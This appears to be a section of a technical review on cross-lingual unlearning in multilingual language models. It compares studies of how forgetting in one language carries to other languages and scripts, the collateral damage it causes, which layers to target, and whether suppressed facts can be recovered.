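- SimNPO drops p₀ and adjusts for the length of the answer.
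- DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model to prefer a refusal to the right answer.
- RMU (representation misdirection) pushes the model's internal states on unwanted text towards a random vector and holds its other states in place.

### How far forgetting carries over

*Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) introduced the problem and measured what BLOOM retained in other languages after unlearning in English only. Several teams have since translated the TOFU benchmark. Results from different studies are hard to compare because the teams use different models and scores, and new benchmarks such as *μ²-Bench* (2026) keep appearing.

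In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, used DPO in one language to make it forget 1% of the authors, and had another model judge whether its answers were still right. The table shows the change in the score, out of 100, when they asked questions in the language the model had learned the facts in.

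| Facts taught in | Score before | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning in English removed much of what the model had learned in German and Turkish, little of what it had learned in Russian, and nothing of what it had learned in Chinese. Xiang and colleagues conclude that both script and language family matter. Turkish is unrelated to English but uses the same alphabet, so script seems to matter more here. The effect also depended on direction. Unlearning in English removed 41 points from facts taught in German, while unlearning in German removed only 17 from facts taught in English. They suggest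 that forgetting spreads more strongly from languages with a lot of training text, such as English and Chinese. The results for English fit this explanation, but forgetting spread less from Chinese than from most other languages in the table.

Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score of the model taught in Turkish by 55 points, even though that model had scored only 11 when asked in English. Xiang and colleagues found that a model can often retrieve an answer that it cannot express in the language of the question. When they told the model taught in English to answer German questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. English questions can therefore retrieve a fact learned in Turkish, so unlearning in English can affect that fact.

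These models learned each fact in only one language, whereas a real model may be trained on it in dozens. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught Aya-Expanse 8B the TOFU facts in ten languages, then made it unlearn the facts about two authors in one language at a time. The model mostly forgot them only in the language used for unlearning, though some forgetting spread between pairs such as English and French. The patterns were similar across three unlearning methods (GradDiff, GradDiff with an extra penalty for drifting from the original model, and NPO), with correlations between 0.77 and 0.92. Similarity in grammar predicted the spread best, although related languages often also share vocabulary and script.

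Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, found a similar imbalance in Llama 3.1 8B, which they had taught chemistry questions in seven languages. Gradient ascent in English lowered English accuracy from 86% to 28% and accuracy in the other languages from 64–80% to 43–55%. Gradient ascent in Hindi lowered Hindi accuracy from 64% to 2% but did not change accuracy in the other languages.

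The widest test comes from Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, who cover 174 combinations of language and script. They measure what remains of a fact as

R = (p(unlearned) − p(reference)) / (p(taught) − p(reference))

where each p is the average probability of the right answer and the reference model never saw the facts. An R of 0 means the fact is as inaccessible as it is in the reference model, and 1 means that unlearning achieved nothing. The table gives averages for models taught and unlearned in a single language. Removal is 1 − R, in per cent.

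| Method | Removed in that language | Removed in other languages | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

GradDiff seems to carry over best to other languages, but a removal of 110.5% means that the right answers became less likely than in a model never trained on them. This excessive suppression could reveal which facts someone tried to remove.

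The effect of unlearning can also vary within one language, depending on script and wording. Skow and colleagues made a model forget facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters, with the answers still in the normal Hindi script. In one example, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the question in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in Hindi script. After another unlearning run, the right answer had an average token probability of 0.827 with one English phrasing of a question and 0.621 with another. So, as with edits, a failure to unlearn a fact in another language doesn't prove that the model stores a separate copy of it.

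Unlearning in every language would close more of these gaps, but Skow and colleagues found that it did more damage to retained facts and general multilingual ability. They therefore developed a way to pick a few languages for which the model's internal states best match those for the rest. Depending on the model and data, unlearned facts were 7.8% to 27.3% less accessible in the other languages with this method than when languages were selected uniformly.

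### Damage that looks like forgetting

A model that has become worse at Thai will also answer fewer Thai questions about the facts it was meant to forget. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested for this by pairing each fact to be forgotten with a similar one to be kept, such as facts about two hurricanes in the same season. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both sets of facts in ten languages, then had it unlearn the first set in one language at a time. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

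| Model | Forget: same language | Forget: other languages | Keep: same language | Keep: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Trained without the facts | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| GradDiff | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.231 | 0.214 |
| NPO | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.739 | 0.391 |
| SimNPO | 0.147 | 0.164 | 0.779 | 0.433 |

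Shao and colleagues describe forgetting in the other languages as incomplete because scores there are higher than in the language used for unlearning. But every average score is lower than that of the model that never learned the facts, so on average the methods removed too much. The averages also combine very different scores. Unlearning with GradDiff in Bengali left a score of 0.519 in English, while unlearning with it in English left only 0.009 in Bengali.

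The unlearning methods NPO and SimNPO preserved neighbouring facts almost perfectly in the language used for retention training, but scores on those facts fell by over 40% in the other languages. Scores on the facts meant to be forgotten fell further, so some of the forgetting was specific to them, but much of it was general damage. Accuracy on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, also fell from 80.9% to between 53.1% and 71.9% across the six methods tested.

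Unlearning facts in one language can do the most damage in another. When Farashah and colleagues unlearned facts in Hindi, the model's ability to predict ordinary text suffered most in Farsi, and unlearning in French did the most harm in Indonesian. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports that English-only unlearning can make a model reply in a different language from the question. A test that checks for the answer only in the question's language could count a fact as forgotten even though the model gave it in another language.

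A method that works on directions in the weights did less harm. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, translated TOFU into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish and added romanized versions of the Chinese and Hindi. Their method, UNLEARN, trains the model's layers one at a time on the unwanted facts, finds the main directions in which the weights change, and removes those directions. After unlearning in English with UNLEARN, Llama 3 passed the TOFU test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but not in Hindi script, where the p-value was 0.04. The other methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, all failed when the team unlearned in English and tested in Spanish, or the reverse.

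Lizzo and Heck then separated the directions shared by all the languages from those specific to one language. Removing the shared directions made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing those specific to one language made it forget them mainly in that language. This suggests that facts have both shared and language-specific parts. However, the method finds directions by training the model to produce the facts, so, like an edit, it may not show where the model first stored them.

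### Which layers to change

Li and colleagues argue that the main problem is depth. Their method, MUTE, changes only one layer, which they choose using two measurements. The first is how similar the model's internal states are for the same question in different languages. The second is how strongly the states cluster by language:

LRDS = (similarity of unrelated texts in one language) − (similarity of unrelated texts in different languages)

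A suitable layer has above-average similarity across languages and an LRDS near the model's minimum. In Llama 3.1 8B, layers 8 to 23 of 32 qualify, which is roughly where other studies place the space that languages share in decoder-only models.

To compare depths, the team fine-tuned Llama on 203 chemistry questions and about 2,000 history and law questions in seven languages. They then used RMU to remove the chemistry knowledge, training only on English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

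| Layer changed | Chemistry, all seven languages | History and law, three training languages | History and law, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 69.3 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 47.3 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 61.7 | 31.8 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 65.3 | 46.8 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 49.8 |
| 30 | 74.0 | 69.3 | 51.5 |

When RMU was used on Llama, changing layer 2 removed the chemistry knowledge but ruined the model's knowledge of the other subjects in German, French, Hindi and Italian. Changing layer 30 removed nothing, even in English. Changing the middle layers gave the best balance between removing the chemistry and keeping the other subjects, and training on German, French and Italian instead gave almost the same result.

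It is less clear with other methods and models. SimNPO at layer 2 also removed the chemistry, but accuracy on history and law in the four other languages was 46.5%, the same as at layer 9. The harm at layer 2 may therefore come from RMU's random vectors more than from the depth. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rule selects layers 19 to 24 of 28. The team chose layer 19, and changing it left chemistry accuracy at 15.8%. Changing layer 12, outside the selected range, left only 1.6%, though accuracy on history and law was slightly lower (11.7% instead of 13.3%). Layer 23, inside the range, left 33.7%. Similarity between languages is therefore not a reliable way to choose the best layer.

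Scores of 0% to 2% suggest that the model no longer responds to chemistry questions in the expected way. The questions have four options, so a model that had merely forgotten the answers should still get about a quarter right if it picks an option each time. The readout from the model's internal states supports this. It gave the right English answer a probability of 23.0% before the model was taught the questions, 29.4% after, and 1.5% once RMU had changed layer 9. Real removal should have brought the probability back to about 23%, but Li and colleagues take the low figure as proof of genuine removal.

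It is also unclear whether MUTE can remove one fact and leave related facts intact, because the team checked only history and law, not other chemistry. A broad disruption would explain why the effect reached Hindi so easily. Verma and colleagues found that an English edit to the same model has little effect at the key for a Hindi name, but RMU doesn't depend on matching one key because it scrambles the model's states for the whole set of questions.

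Successful unlearning in the middle layers also doesn't show that the model has only one copy of each fact. If several copies feed into the same middle-layer state, scrambling that state blocks all the copies without erasing them.

### Forgotten facts that came back

Xiang and colleagues studied unlearning that was not confined to one layer. They compared the last token's vector for the same question in different languages, before and after unlearning. The similarity between languages hardly changed in the early and middle layers. Most of the change appeared in the late layers, where the model turns its answer into words. They concluded that unlearning mostly suppresses facts and leaves the space the languages share largely intact.

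Similarity scores alone would be weak evidence for this, since even unrelated questions have very similar vectors in these models. In another of the team's analyses, the vectors for Chinese questions from before and after unlearning formed separate groups by layer 10 of 28, so the earlier layers do change.

The stronger evidence is that much of the knowledge could be recovered. The team estimated the general shift that unlearning causes inside the model, using authors other than the forgotten ones. Reversing this shift recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma 2 9B. The reversal involved no retraining, and the estimate did not use the forgotten facts, so the information must still have been in the weights. Random changes of the same size recovered much less. An estimate made only from English questions also worked in the other languages, though less evenly,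 which suggests that the languages largely share the same suppression.

The recovery figures are a worst case because the team tuned the strength of the reversal on the forgotten questions themselves. DPO trains a model to refuse, and a general refusal may be easier to undo than the loss of particular facts, but gradient ascent and NPO, which don't teach refusal, gave similar results. The forgotten set covered only two authors, and the model had learned those facts through fine-tuning. Facts learned in pretraining may behave differently.

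### Whether the two findings conflict

Li and colleagues found that changing a late layer had almost no effect on the answers, whereas Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning changes the answers and shows up mostly in late layers. These findings seem to conflict, but the two experiments measured different things. Li's team allowed only the weights of one layer near the output to change, while Xiang's team looked at where the model's vectors differed after unlearning. Small changes to the weights of many layers can add up in the residual stream and become visible only near the end, so late differences in the vectors do not mean that only late weights changed.

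The findings are consistent if ordinary unlearning changes the model's answer in the easiest way, by interfering with how it expresses the fact, while MUTE forces the change to happen in earlier layers. Both findings would then support the view that decoders retrieve a fact before their last layers, as well as the practical advice to intervene in the middle layers.

It remains disputed whether the middle-layer method erases anything. Li and colleagues report no attempt to recover the chemistry, and a missing fact and a scrambled state would look the same in their readout. If someone applied the recovery test to a model treated with MUTE and recovered little, the claim of erasure would be much stronger, though another method might still recover more. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to say that MUTE blocks access in every language tested.

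Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, propose three increasingly strict levels of testing. A model should fail to produce the fact when asked the original questions, then when asked in other wordings, languages and scripts, and finally when someone deliberately tries to recover it. MUTE has passed the language part of the second level, while the models in Xiang's study failed the third. Passing all three would not prove that a fact has been deleted, but a company that has tested only English questions has very little basis for saying that it has.

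### What to expect in encoders

Nobody appears to have published a study of unlearning facts in mBERT, XLM-R or another multilingual encoder. Lizzo and Heck cite research on mBERT's shared space but tested only decoders. Xiang and colleagues used XLM-R, but only to judge the decoders' answers. Any expectation about encoders has to come from studies of neurons and editing, which did not test removing facts.

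That work suggests that unlearning facts only in English would probably leave many of them accessible in other languages, especially those with different scripts. Zhao and colleagues found only a partial overlap between mBERT's active neurons for a fact in two languages, and Xu, Hou and colleagues' English-only version of MEND changed only about a quarter of the answers. If unlearning did affect other languages, one would have to check, as in decoders, whether it had just damaged the model generally.

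The best depth for unlearning is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues found mBERT's shared neurons mostly in its last layers, so changes there might affect several languages at once, unlike changes to Llama's last layers. But if those neurons only help to express an answer, targeting them could cause the same kind of suppression that Xiang's team reversed. The early to middle layers are also worth testing, because the mask-filling model LLaDA has an early recall site.

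MUTE's method for choosing a layer might also give unclear results. In most of Ai and colleagues' XLM-R models, vectors and predictions did not converge at the same depth, so a rule based on vectors could pick a different layer from a rule based on predictions.

Encoders would need a broader test of forgetting as well. A model that no longer fills in "The capital of Canada is ___" may still complete "Ottawa is the capital of ___". An encoder's keys can depend on the whole sentence, so the forgetting may also depend heavily on the wording used in training. A fair test would mask each part of the fact in turn, in several phrasings and languages, and compare the right answer's probability with that of other candidates. Refusals are little help because an encoder that fills a single blank cannot reply "I don't know".

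Unlearning would be easier to study in encoders in one respect. mBERT is small and was trained only on Wikipedia, so researchers could remove a set of facts from that text and train a second copy without them. This would take far less compute than retraining an 8-billion-parameter decoder, and the second copy would be a proper reference for unlearning facts learned in the original training instead of invented ones added afterwards.
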